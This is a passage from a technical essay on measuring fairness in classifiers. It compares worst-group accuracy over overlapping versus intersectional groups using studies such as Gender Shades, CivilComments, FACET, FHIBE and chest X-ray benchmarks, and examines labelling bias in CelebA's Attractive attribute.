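The rates are equal across races and across sexes, so the classifier passes both checks, even though sex and race together completely determine its decisions. If the true labels are also random, the false positive rates follow the same pattern.

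This example concerns differences between groups, whereas worst-group accuracy measures the lowest accuracy in any group. With random labels, the classifier is right half the time in every overlapping group, so its worst-group accuracy would already be poor. The bound above shows why accuracy is harder to gerrymander. Each intersection here is half of any overlapping group that contains it, so its accuracy could not fall below 80% while accuracy in those groups stayed at 90%. A severe failure can go unnoticed only in an intersection that is a small part of every overlapping group it belongs to, like the old men in the smile example.

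Kearns and colleagues also treat small groups differently. For false positives, their condition on each group $g$ is

$$\Pr[\,g,\ y=0\,] \cdot \left|\mathrm{FP}(g) - \mathrm{FP}\right| \le \gamma$$

The first factor is the share of all people who are in the group and have a negative label. The second is the difference between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is the amount of unfairness allowed. A tiny group can therefore have a very different rate and still satisfy the condition, whereas worst-group accuracy does not account for group size. In the smile example, the equivalent measure for missed smiles is 0.016 for old men and 0.008 for men as a whole.

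Kearns and colleagues tested this on records of 1,994 US communities, where the task was to predict which ones had high rates of violent crime. A group could be any set of communities whose weighted sum of 18 race-related measures exceeded a cutoff. There are far too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning methods can often find one in practice. Their training procedure alternates between an "auditor", which looks for the group with the largest violation, and a "learner", which adjusts the classifier in response.

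The resulting classifiers ranged from about 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to about 21% error with no unfairness. Predicting low crime everywhere would give 30% error. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean a 10-point difference in false positive rate for a group whose low-crime members make up a quarter of all communities. These results come from the training data, so they show that the trade-off exists but not how it would carry over to new communities.

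The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which several common fairness methods often satisfied constraints on single attributes but substantially violated them on intersections, so the problem is not limited to invented examples.

### *Gender Shades*

In *Gender Shades*, the best-known case in image classification, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces as female or male, as sold in April and May 2017. Existing face datasets contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They had a dermatologist assign each face one of six skin types, then merged the types into "lighter" and "darker". They chose skin type over race because racial categories vary between countries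 and people within one category can look very different.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
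| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus precision, but the numbers fit the share of each group that the system got wrong. On the South African photographs, for instance, they write that Microsoft's only errors were on darker-skinned women, and this matches the reported error rates of 23.8% for that group and zero for the others.)

With the four overlapping groups, worst-group accuracy is 87.1% for Microsoft, 78.7% for Face++ and 77.6% for IBM, but with the four intersections it falls to 79.2%, 65.5% and 65.3%, respectively. Microsoft's error rate for women is an average over about 271 darker-skinned and 296 lighter-skinned women, and roughly 56 of the 61 errors were on darker-skinned women.

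The intersections also show that skin type makes a difference to Face++'s error rate only for women. Its overall error rate is 16.5% for darker skin and 4.7% for lighter skin, but among men the rates are 0.7% and 0.8%.

Differences in picture quality are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The European photographs tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African photographs alone, which had consistent lighting and pose and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8% and 36.0%, and no other group's exceeded 5.7%. Buolamwini and Gebru caution that skin colour itself may not be the cause, since it could be correlated with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

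*Gender Shades* evaluates systems that predict sex, so sex is the target label in the terms used here. Its four intersections cross that label with one attribute, skin type, as the usual four CelebA groups cross the hair-colour label with sex. The paper is usually cited as evidence for intersecting two protected attributes, but its results are equally good evidence for crossing one attribute with the label. They are weaker evidence about the effect of adding intersections of attributes to a benchmark that already crosses an attribute with the label.

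### From 16 to 72 groups on CivilComments

In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, Setlur and colleagues (2023) scored eight training methods on the sixteen CivilComments groups, then again after adding a toxic and a non-toxic group for each pair of identities, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians. Eight identities form 28 pairs, so this adds 56 groups, for a total of 72.

Besides ERM and group DRO, they tested CVaR DRO, which trains on the fraction of the data with the highest loss and doesn't use group labels. LfF and JTT give more weight to examples on which a preliminary or parallel model does poorly, and RWY balances the two classes. Their own method, BR-DRO, which has two versions, also gives more weight to difficult examples, but only to sets that a simple rule can pick out.

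| Method | Worst of 16 groups | Worst of 72 groups | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.2% | 52.8% | −4.4 |
| LfF | 58.9% | 51.7% | −7.2 |
| RWY | 67.7% | 61.9% | −5.8 |
| JTT | 69.4% | 60.5% | −8.9 |
| CVaR DRO | 60.2% | 56.5% | −3.7 |
| BR-DRO (VIB) | 68.7% | 62.9% | −5.8 |
| BR-DRO (ℓ₂) | 68.9% | 62.5% | −6.4 |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 63.0% | −7.0 |

Each figure is an average over five runs, with a standard error of between 0.5 and 1.1 points.

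Every method's worst-group score fell by about 4 to 9 points. No score could have risen, because the 72 groups include the original sixteen, so the informative part is the size of the drop. Some of the drop may come from the pair groups being smaller and therefore noisier.

Group DRO, which was trained on the sixteen groups, lost 7.0 points when the list grew. The drop is probably not specific to training on a fixed list, because JTT and LfF, which use no group labels in training, lost slightly more.

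The order of the methods changed a little. JTT fell from second with 16 groups to fifth with 72, behind RWY and both versions of BR-DRO. These methods differ by only one or two points, so the change is weak evidence about which is better. The large differences remained, with group DRO leading ERM by 12.8 points with 16 groups and 10.2 with 72.

These 72 groups overlap and are not full intersections. For example, a comment that mentions men, Christians and Black people belongs to three single-identity groups and three pair groups. Worst-group accuracy over all 512 full intersections could be even lower.

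### Full intersections or a short list

With two binary attributes, there is little reason to prefer overlapping groups. Both designs have eight groups, and the intersections carry more information because their accuracies and sizes determine the accuracy of every overlapping group, but not the other way round.

The case for a short list of groups gets stronger as attributes are added. A reader can notice from sixteen accuracies that a filter misses abuse aimed at Christians in particular. Few readers will check 512 accuracies that way, so the report is in practice reduced to one number, often the accuracy on a group with few examples.

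Kearns and colleagues argue that having many groups is not a large statistical obstacle. Although $d$ attributes define $2^d$ groups, the data needed to estimate all the required quantities grows only in proportion to $d$. This argument suits their measure, which discounts small groups. Worst-group accuracy does not discount them, so each intersection needs enough images to measure its accuracy.

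Groups can also be split too finely. If every image were its own group, worst-group accuracy would be zero for any classifier that made a single mistake. Kearns and colleagues similarly argue that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies, if that group can be defined afterwards. A researcher should therefore choose the groups from a restricted set before seeing the results.

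An automatic search that returns only the worst group it finds avoids long tables, but that group may be hard to describe. A developer learns much less from "communities where a weighted sum of 18 measures exceeds a cutoff" than from "darker-skinned women".

Adding only pairs of attributes, as Setlur and colleagues did, is a reasonable compromise. With $k$ binary attributes, counting both values of each, the overlapping groups and all the pairs come to $2k^2$ groups. That is 128 for eight attributes, which is still a lot, but every group has a short name, and the groups do not keep shrinking as attributes are added. However, the evaluation can miss a failure limited to a combination of three attributes.

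On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues could have used full intersections without evaluating more groups. Crossing sex, age and attractiveness with hair colour gives sixteen groups, and every photograph belongs to one of them. Evaluating these groups would reveal, for example, a failure on old blond men, which the overlapping design could miss, but it would not show whether hair texture misleads the model.

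## Protected attributes as the basis for groups

Half of the sixteen groups that Zhai and colleagues defined on CelebA divide people by sex or age. The argument for grouping by protected attributes such as sex, age and race has three premises:

1. Unequal error between these groups is a recognised wrong. Few people would say the same about straight-haired and wavy-haired people.
2. A researcher can fix the groups before seeing the model, so the results cannot influence the choice.
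3. Different studies use the same groups, so readers can compare them.

### Unequal error as a wrong

The best-known dispute about unequal error concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which was the standard the tool's makers used. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains, an imperfect tool cannot meet that standard and also have equal error rates when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

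If a tool has the same error rates in both groups, its precision is lower in the group that reoffends less often, and worst-group accuracy does not reflect this difference. Anyone who scores crossed groups in effect sides with ProPublica and treats error rates as more important than precision.

Philosophers disagree about which statistical differences between groups indicate unfairness. Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that the only statistical requirement of fairness is that a score means the same thing in every group. Babic and Johnson King think fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. Hellman (2020) takes an intermediate position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that a difference in that ratio is not itself unfair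 but is a good reason to suspect unfairness.

Lazar and Stone's account of unfairness comes closest to the practice of worst-group evaluation. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably burdening the advantaged group. The minimum accuracy over groups does not measure whether the worst group is disadvantaged or how much an improvement would burden everyone else. On CelebA, the worst group is usually blond men, who have not historically been oppressed as a group and suffer little harm when a model fails to classify their hair as blond.

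Sex is a protected attribute, but whether an error gap between the sexes is wrong also depends on how the errors affect people. The blond-hair task is a reasonable test of training methods but a poor measure of discrimination.

### Perceived and self-reported attributes

The other two premises depend on what a dataset records under "sex" or "race". CelebA's labels came from 50 paid participants aged 20 to 30 in mainland China, according to a description quoted in *Fairness GAN* (2018). The Male and Young columns therefore record how celebrities looked to these labellers. CelebA has no column for race. To study skin tone, *Fairness GAN* used its researchers' own judgements of one photograph of each of the 10,177 celebrities, then copied each label to that person's other photographs.

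Two later benchmarks were made with much more care. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues at Meta (2023) built *FACET* by hiring trained annotators to label people in existing photographs. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI (2025) built FHIBE, described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, by paying people to submit pictures of themselves and describe themselves.

| | FACET | FHIBE |
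|---|---|---|
| Images | about 32,000 | 10,318 |
| People | about 50,000 | 1,981 |
| Sex or gender | Perceived gender presentation | Self-reported pronouns |
| Age | Perceived, in three bands | Self-reported, in five bands |
| Skin | Ten tones (Monk scale) | Six types (Fitzpatrick scale) |
| Race | Left out | Self-reported ancestry, in 5 regions and 20 subregions |

FACET's annotators worked in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan. How dark a person's skin looks in a photograph depends on the lighting and on the annotator's own skin tone. Three annotators therefore judged each person, and each annotator picked at least two neighbouring tones, so one person can count towards several skin-tone groups. Gustafson and colleagues left race out because annotators cannot reliably see it and because being assigned the wrong race can distress people.

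Annotators could also answer that they could not tell, and they gave no gender presentation for 11% of people and no age for 21%. People without a label for an attribute belong to none of its groups. They are probably harder to see than average, so the group scores may be better than the model's score on everyone.

Self-reporting avoids guesswork but is expensive. Xiang and colleagues collected 28,703 images and kept 10,318. This cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost around $450,000 more. The participants are also not representative of the world's population. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe, and Sony AI warns in its *data card* that older people are underrepresented.

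Self-reported labels suit the moral argument better, since the wrong is done to people who belong to a group, not to people who only appear to an annotator to belong to it. Labels that annotators assign by appearance also tend to make gaps look smaller. If annotators put a random 10% of each of two equally large groups into the other one, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 8.

Real labeling mistakes are systematic, which can be worse than if they were random. Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, often misgendered people who use he/him pronouns and have long hair. An annotator might make the same mistake about the same person, and the model's error would then count as correct.

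A model's only input is the image, so if its output depends on how people look, perceived labels may still track its behaviour more closely than self-reported ones. A dataset with both kinds of label could show which matters more for a given model.

### What the two benchmarks found

FACET has 52 classes of people, such as nurses and gardeners. Gustafson and colleagues mostly compare groups by recall within a class, such as the share of each group's nurses that the model recognises. CLIP's recall was 21.7 points higher for dancers and 12.9 points higher for nurses when annotators perceived the person as a woman. For gardeners, it was 16.4 points higher when annotators perceived the person as a man.

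They also tested intersections of attributes on a detector that draws a box around each person. The score below is average recall, the share of people whose predicted box overlaps the true box closely enough, averaged over ten overlap thresholds. "Lighter" covers the three lightest skin tones and "darker" the three darkest.

| Hair type | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 78.1 | 71.5 | 6.6 |
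| Coily | 76.7 | 73.4 | 3.3 |
| Dreadlocks | 77.1 | 74.7 | 2.4 |
| Wavy | 76.1 | 75.8 | 0.3 |
| Curly | 75.0 | 74.8 | 0.2 |
| Straight | 75.6 | 76.1 | −0.5 |

The gap between skin tones nearly disappears for three of the six hair types. It is largest for bald people, so hair texture cannot fully explain the gap.

FHIBE allows much finer intersections. Crossing pronouns, age band, ancestry subregion and skin type gives 1,234 groups, with between 1 and 1,129 images each and a median of 9. Xiang and colleagues ran models for eight tasks, such as finding faces or estimating a body's pose, and found the largest disparities between intersections. Some of this disparity comes simply from splitting the data into more groups, so the makeup of the best and worst groups is more informative. People aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry were more often in the best groups,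 while people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often in the worst.

Individual models could differ greatly from this pattern. Of two face detectors, one did worst on he/him users of African ancestry with fairly light skin (type II). The other did best on she/her users with the same ancestry and skin type, and worst on he/him users of European ancestry with type IV skin. A developer therefore cannot assume that two models will do worst on the same group.

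### Choosing the groups in advance

Protected attributes have the advantage that researchers can decide to report accuracy for women and men without first looking at a model's errors. But a researcher who chooses age as an attribute must still decide where to divide it. CelebA divides young from old at whatever age the labellers had in mind, while FACET uses two dividing lines, at 25 and 65. A researcher who tried several dividing lines and reported the widest gap would be choosing groups after seeing the results, even though age is a protected attribute.

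Researchers can also choose which results to show. Gustafson and colleagues illustrated age gaps in another detector with the three classes where the gaps were largest. Average recall for backpackers was 45.4 if they looked young and 29.8 if they looked old, while for trumpeters it was 22.8 and 38.4. They explain how they picked these classes and report all 52 in an appendix, but a reader who saw only the backpacker result would still get a wrong idea of how age affects the model.

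To guard against this, Xiang and colleagues compare the best and worst intersections only among groups of at least ten people, and they require stronger evidence for each difference as the number of comparisons grows. These rules would work equally well for groups based on hair texture or background. Whether groups are fixed in advance depends on the researcher, and protected attributes only make it easier to do so.

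### Comparing studies

Detectors find people with lighter skin more accurately in FACET, but people with darker skin more accurately in FHIBE.

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE's records of pose, camera and surroundings to look for other differences between the images. For one detector, accuracy rose with the number of visible body points, such as elbows and knees. Among images with many visible points, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between skin tones. The smaller sample may partly explain this, but most likely the detector struggles with partly hidden bodies, and the two datasets differ in whose bodies are partly hidden. The datasets also use different skin tone scales, and Gustafson and colleagues had rejected FHIBE's scale as unreliable for labelling photographs.

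Many chest X-ray studies use the same two large hospital datasets, MIMIC-CXR from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, so their results might seem easier to compare. *CheXclusion* (2020), an early study of bias in this field, compared classifiers across sex, age, race and type of insurance, using insurance as a rough stand-in for income.

Yang and colleagues include MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert in SubpopBench. The target label for both is "No Finding", which means that the patient has no illness. Combining the two label values with gender and three race categories (White, Black and Other) gives twelve groups in each dataset. The smallest group has 7,846 of the 303,591 training images in MIMIC-CXR and 506 of 167,093 in CheXpert.

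The moral premise is much stronger for this label than for hair colour, because a false positive means that the model classifies a sick patient as healthy. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) summarises earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who found that such underdiagnosis differs significantly between protected groups and often affects historically disadvantaged ones.

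Later studies of the same hospitals use different groups. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) sorts MIMIC-CXR patients into Asian, Black and White, with no "Other" category. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses an expanded release of CheXpert and adds a split at age 60.

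| Study | Race categories | Crossed with | Target label | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | White, Black, Other | Gender and label | No Finding | Worst-group accuracy |
| Gupta and colleagues | Asian, Black, White | Nothing | Eight labels, one at a time | AUROC |
| Bissoto and colleagues | White, Black, Asian | Nothing | Enlarged heart | Several |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. Gupta and colleagues also resample their test images so that each demographic group is equally large and disease is equally common in each. This removes one source of spurious differences but makes their figures harder to compare with those in other papers. They find that gaps by race vary by diagnosis, so results for different target labels would not be comparable even if the categories matched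 perfectly.

Bissoto and colleagues' results also show why crossing matters here. Sensitivity and specificity are the true positive and true negative rates for enlarged hearts.

| Patients | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 88% | 48% | 94% |
| Women | 87% | 46% | 93% |
| Up to 60 | 91% | 51% | 95% |
| Over 60 | 84% | 45% | 92% |
| White | 87% | 43% | 94% |
| Black | 83% | 60% | 89% |
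| Asian | 86% | 48% | 93% |

The model is least accurate for Black patients, but it detects a larger share of their enlarged hearts than of any other group's and gives them more false alarms. When the groups are also split by label, the worst one is White patients with enlarged hearts, and the model misses 57% of these cases. Two studies using the same data, model and racial categories could therefore name different races as the worst served.

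### Coarse racial categories

A category such as "Asian" or "Other" can also be too broad. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, studied this with about 418,000 emergency visits to the Boston hospital that MIMIC-CXR comes from. They used patient records rather than images to predict whether a patient would be admitted, would soon die or need intensive care, or would return within three days.

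Patients had reported their own race, some in broad terms ("Asian") and some more precisely ("Asian - Chinese"). Movva and colleagues compared 4 coarse groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino and White) with 26 granular ones inside them. If $M$ is a performance score, $c$ a coarse group and $g$ a granular one, they compared two standard deviations (SD):

$$V_{\text{between}} = \mathrm{SD}_{c}(M_c) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c}\mathrm{SD}_{g \in c}(M_g)$$

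They calculated both for three outcomes and four scores. Variation within the coarse groups was larger in 9 of the 12 cases, sometimes more than twice as large.

Small groups give noisier scores, which could inflate the variation measured within coarse groups. Movva and colleagues checked this by shrinking the coarse groups to the average size of the granular ones, and they got the same result in the same 9 cases. Group size also had no significant relation to model performance in most comparisons. How often each outcome occurs seems to matter more. Brazilian patients, whom the study counts as White, are hospitalized less often than White patients overall, and the model misses a larger share of those who are.

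However, the average gives every granular group equal weight, and most patients are not in the small groups. About 92% of White patients gave no more precise category, so the variation among White patients comes largely from a few thousand people. This would call for caution in interpreting an average, but worst-group accuracy also ignores group size. On a benchmark with three racial categories, a model could have respectable worst-group accuracy and still do badly on Korean patients, who would fall under "Other" in SubpopBench's scheme with everyone else who is neither White nor Black.

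Even with more precise categories, researchers still have to decide which group each category belongs to before they can compare groups. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, which studied visits to the same hospital and others, excluded Brazilian patients because they might identify as either White or Black.

### Gaps with another cause

The more serious limit is that a performance gap between protected groups can be caused by something other than the protected attribute. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) construct an example from CheXpert in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. For the task of detecting fluid around the lungs, they select training images so that the presence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other.

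On such data, a model that relied only on pacemakers would be right 95% of the time for one sex and 80% for the other, even though it didn't use the patient's sex. On test images where pacemakers and diagnosis are unrelated, it would be useless, but equally accurate for both sexes at 50%. Equal accuracy for women and men therefore does not prove that a model has learned the right thing.

The example imitates a real case in which chest drains and heart-monitor wires explained a gap between the sexes. FHIBE has similar cases. A face detector did worse on people with he/him pronouns partly because more of them were bald, and face-verification models did worse on people with she/her pronouns because their hairstyles varied more. In the second case, Xiang and colleagues suggest making the model robust to different hairstyles instead of collecting more pictures of women.

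Gupta and colleagues checked for such causes by testing whether the model could tell people's race or sex, and found that this predicted little. The early layers of their network carried the least information about race, but models built on those layers had some of the largest performance gaps.

Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to find the groups, clustering X-rays by the classifier's predictions and image features from a second model. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the resulting 15 groups, compared with 83% to 91% across groups based on sex, age and race. The clusters reflected the angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices more than who the patient was. The comparison is somewhat biased in the algorithm's favor, because it had access to the predictions. The classifier had called nearly every patient in the 61% group positive, but this doesn't explain why it failed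 on that group.

A gap between protected groups is real for the people in them, whatever its cause. If a hospital's model misses more illness in women because of chest drains, women still go untreated more often, and only a comparison by sex will show that. But that comparison is a poor guide to fixing the model. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a disparity between groups is not a sufficient reason to use those groups in training, and that doing so can make matters worse.

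## Labeller-driven attributes as the basis for groups

A *labeller-driven attribute* records a labeller's subjective judgement, such as whether a person in a CelebA image is attractive. Sex and age, by contrast, are facts that someone could check, even though CelebA's labellers judged them by appearance. Researchers group images by labeller-driven attributes to expose labelling bias, the systematic preferences of the people who labelled the data.

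Attractive is the labeller-driven attribute in the design of Zhai and colleagues, where it accounts for four of the sixteen groups.

### What labelling bias is not

Labelling bias in an attribute changes which group an image belongs to, while an error in the target label also changes whether the model's prediction counts as correct. Suppose a model correctly classifies a blond woman as blond. If a labeller recorded her as not blond, her photograph is grouped with the non-blond women and the prediction counts as a mistake. If the labeller instead recorded her as a man, her photograph is grouped with the blond men, but the prediction still counts as correct.

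CelebA contains errors of the first kind. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), a model with a worst-group accuracy of 89% made many of its mistakes on images of blond people who are labelled as not blond in CelebA. Such errors are most harmful when they are more common in one group than another. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that a classifier can then appear fair when evaluated on the recorded labels but have unequal error rates on the true ones.

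Grouping images by a labeller's judgement also differs from grouping them by who labelled them. Checking whether a model does worse on one labeller's images requires knowing who labelled each image. CelebA gives one true-or-false value per attribute and image, with no record of who chose it. Some face datasets include several ratings per face. *Understanding Beauty via Deep Facial Features* (2019) uses one in which 25 volunteers rated the attractiveness of each of 799 women's faces, and another in which 12 people rated each of 2,222 American adults. These ratings show how much raters disagree, but tracing one rater's habits still requires knowing who gave each rating.

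*Fairness GAN* uses Attractive as the target label instead of the grouping attribute. A model trained that way would have perfect accuracy if it reproduced every prejudice in the labels. Zhai and colleagues instead train their models to predict hair colour, and use the Attractive labels only to select and score the finished models.

### The argument for Attractive

Zhai and colleagues' reasoning comes down to four steps:

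1. Attractive is the most subjective of CelebA's forty attributes.
2. Labellers marked more than half of blond people attractive, but less than half of everyone else.
3. They may have found blond hair more attractive, or they may have found women more attractive, since most of the blond people are women.
4. Although the reason is unknown, the attribute represents the labelling biases in CelebA well, so the groups should include it.

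In CelebA's training set, labellers marked 17,008 of the 24,267 images of blond people attractive (70%), and 66,595 of the other 138,503 images (48%). But they also marked 94% of the blond images female, compared with 52% of the rest, so sex could explain much of the difference.

Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2022), in *Through a fair looking-glass*, report the figures needed to estimate how much. In their training split of CelebA, 67.9% of women's images and 27.9% of men's have the Attractive mark. If hair colour made no difference within each sex, the expected shares would be

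$$\text{blond: } 0.943 \times 67.9\% + 0.057 \times 27.9\% = 65.6\%$$

$$\text{not blond: } 0.517 \times 67.9\% + 0.483 \times 27.9\% = 48.6\%$$

Sex alone therefore predicts a difference of 17 points, out of the actual 22.

Age is another possible explanation, because 93% of the images marked attractive are also marked young, according to *SwordBench* (2026). The same calculation for age predicts a much smaller difference:

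| | Blond | Not blond | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked female | 94.3% | 51.7% | 43 |
| Marked young | 83.4% | 76.9% | 6 |
| Marked attractive | 70.1% | 48.1% | 22 |
| Expected attractive, from sex alone | 65.6% | 48.6% | 17 |
| Expected attractive, from age alone | 53.9% | 50.9% | 3 |

The last two differences can't simply be added, because sex and age are themselves related in CelebA.

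The counts also limit how much hair colour can matter among women. Only 1,387 of the blond people are men, so between 15,621 and 17,008 of the 22,880 blond women have the Attractive mark, or 68% to 74%. By Rajabi and colleagues' figures, the share among non-blond women is then between 66% and 68%. The difference between blond and non-blond women is somewhere between roughly 0 and 9 points. (This is approximate, because their training split is somewhat larger than the official one.)

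CelebA's public labels can be used to count the people marked attractive and not attractive among blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men. These eight counts would show whether blond and non-blond people of the same sex are marked attractive at different rates. If they are, splitting the counts by age would show whether age explains the difference.

Even then, the counts could only show an association, because blond celebrities may wear more makeup or pose for more flattering photographs. To test whether labellers prefer blond hair, a researcher could ask people to rate the same faces with the hair digitally recoloured.

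The argument also needs a link between labellers' taste and a hair-colour classifier's mistakes, and there are at least two possibilities. Labellers may have been more willing to label light brown hair blond on faces they found attractive, in which case their taste affected the target label. Or the model may have learned to associate blond hair with makeup or youth, which labellers also found attractive. In the second case, the groups would expose a shortcut that has little to do with labelling bias.

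New annotators could test the first possibility by relabelling hair colour without seeing the original labels. If CelebA's hair labels were wrong in different ways for people marked attractive than for everyone else, that would be direct evidence of the bias Zhai and colleagues had in mind.

### How consistent the labels are

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two annotators independently label 1,000 random CelebA images for all forty attributes. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces and counted how often the two copies had contradictory labels. The last column compares those contradictions with the number that random labelling would produce, so 0 means perfectly consistent and 1 means no better than chance.

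| Attribute | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicates contradicted (of 5,068) | Inconsistency across duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Blond Hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| Wavy Hair | 299 | 441 | 0.194 |
| Straight Hair | 369 | 447 | 0.258 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 |

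Two people labelling by coin flip would disagree on about 500 of the 1,000 images, so 377 disagreements on Attractive is much closer to chance than to perfect agreement. CelebA's own labels are more consistent across duplicates. Perhaps the same labeller often handled both copies, or the labelling company had a standard that Wu and colleagues' annotators didn't know. Either way, the labels can be fairly stable within CelebA even if an outsider would often disagree with them.

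By this measure, Attractive is less subjective than high cheekbones, pointy nose, oval face, arched eyebrows and narrow eyes, which all produced more disagreement. But a precise definition might reduce disagreement about cheekbones, and it is hard to see how one could do the same for attractiveness. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes Attractive and nine other attributes as "subjective", Male as objective, and Young and Blond Hair as semi-subjective.

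CelebA's labels can be wrong even when annotators agree with one another. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about beards on only 34 images, but when the researchers checked 500 images labelled as having a beard in CelebA, about 39% had none. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) cites such errors as a reason to treat the beard attribute as subjective despite the high agreement.

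Wu and colleagues estimated error rates only for the twelve attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time. They give no error rate for Attractive, and it isn't clear what would count as an error.

Some estimates of labelling errors in CelebA count images with any wrong label, so they are much higher than the error rate per label. *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels. Each image has forty labels, so an error rate of 1% per label would be enough to produce this if errors were independent. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) reports 15 mislabelled images in a random 100, counting only five attributes, which implies an error rate of about 3% per label. Such averages are a poor guide to any particular attribute, since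 Wu and colleagues found error rates ranging from under 1% to 57%.

### Different standards for women and men

Overall disagreement does not show whether labellers judged women and men by the same standard. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, looked for this by examining sets of example images. They sorted 26 attributes into three categories:

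| Category | Why they put attributes there | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistently labelled | They often disagreed with the labels and could not tell positive from negative examples | 6 | Straight Hair, Wavy Hair |
| Gender-dependent | The label seems to depend on the person's perceived gender | 6 | Attractive, Young |
| Gender-independent | The labels seem fairly consistent and do not seem to depend on gender | 14 | Blond Hair, Smiling |

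For example, they show men labelled young who look much older than women labelled not young. An attribute in the third category can still be more common in one sex, as earrings are.

This sorting rests on three researchers' impressions, so it is weaker evidence than a count of disagreements. If it is right, though, it affects all the groups in Zhai and colleagues' design except the sex groups. Age is in the same category as attractiveness, and both hair textures are in the inconsistent category.

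On CelebA, the difference between protected and labeller-driven attributes is partly a matter of degree. Age is a protected attribute, but the Young column records labellers' judgements of age, which apparently depended on sex.

Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, give numerical evidence for Attractive. They sorted the other 39 attributes into seven bundles that tend to occur together, then assigned each of the 202,599 images to the bundle it matched best. The table gives the share of images marked attractive in four of the bundles. (The middle two rows follow from their regression coefficients.)

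| Bundle of attributes | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Youth, makeup, jewellery, smiling, blond and wavy hair | 75% | 28% |
| Brown hair and bangs | 60% | 40% |
| Black hair, straight hair and bushy eyebrows | 64% | 39% |
| Facial hair, grey hair, baldness, heavier build, neckties | 6% | 10% |

Labellers marked women attractive more often than men overall, but the odds of an Attractive mark fell far more for women than for men when they did not fit the bundle of youth and makeup. The odds were about 98% lower in the last bundle than in the first for women, and about 72% lower for men.

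The figure for women in the last bundle is uncertain, because few women have facial hair or wear neckties. When Park and He repeated the analysis without using sex to form the bundles, only 255 of the 21,030 images in the corresponding bundle showed women. They found the same general pattern but warn that it does not prove labellers would judge two otherwise similar people differently because of sex.

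In the first three rows, women in the first bundle, which includes blond hair, were the most likely of the three bundles to be called attractive, but men in that bundle were the least likely. A simple preference for blond hair would not produce this reversal, though the reversal isn't strong evidence against such a preference because the bundle has sixteen attributes and many people in it are not blond.

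The main consequence for worst-group evaluation is that "not attractive" describes different sorts of people depending on sex. Most men are given the label, while the minority of women who receive it are more likely to look older or wear less makeup. A single accuracy figure for both sexes therefore combines two quite different sets of images.

### How attribute errors hide a gap

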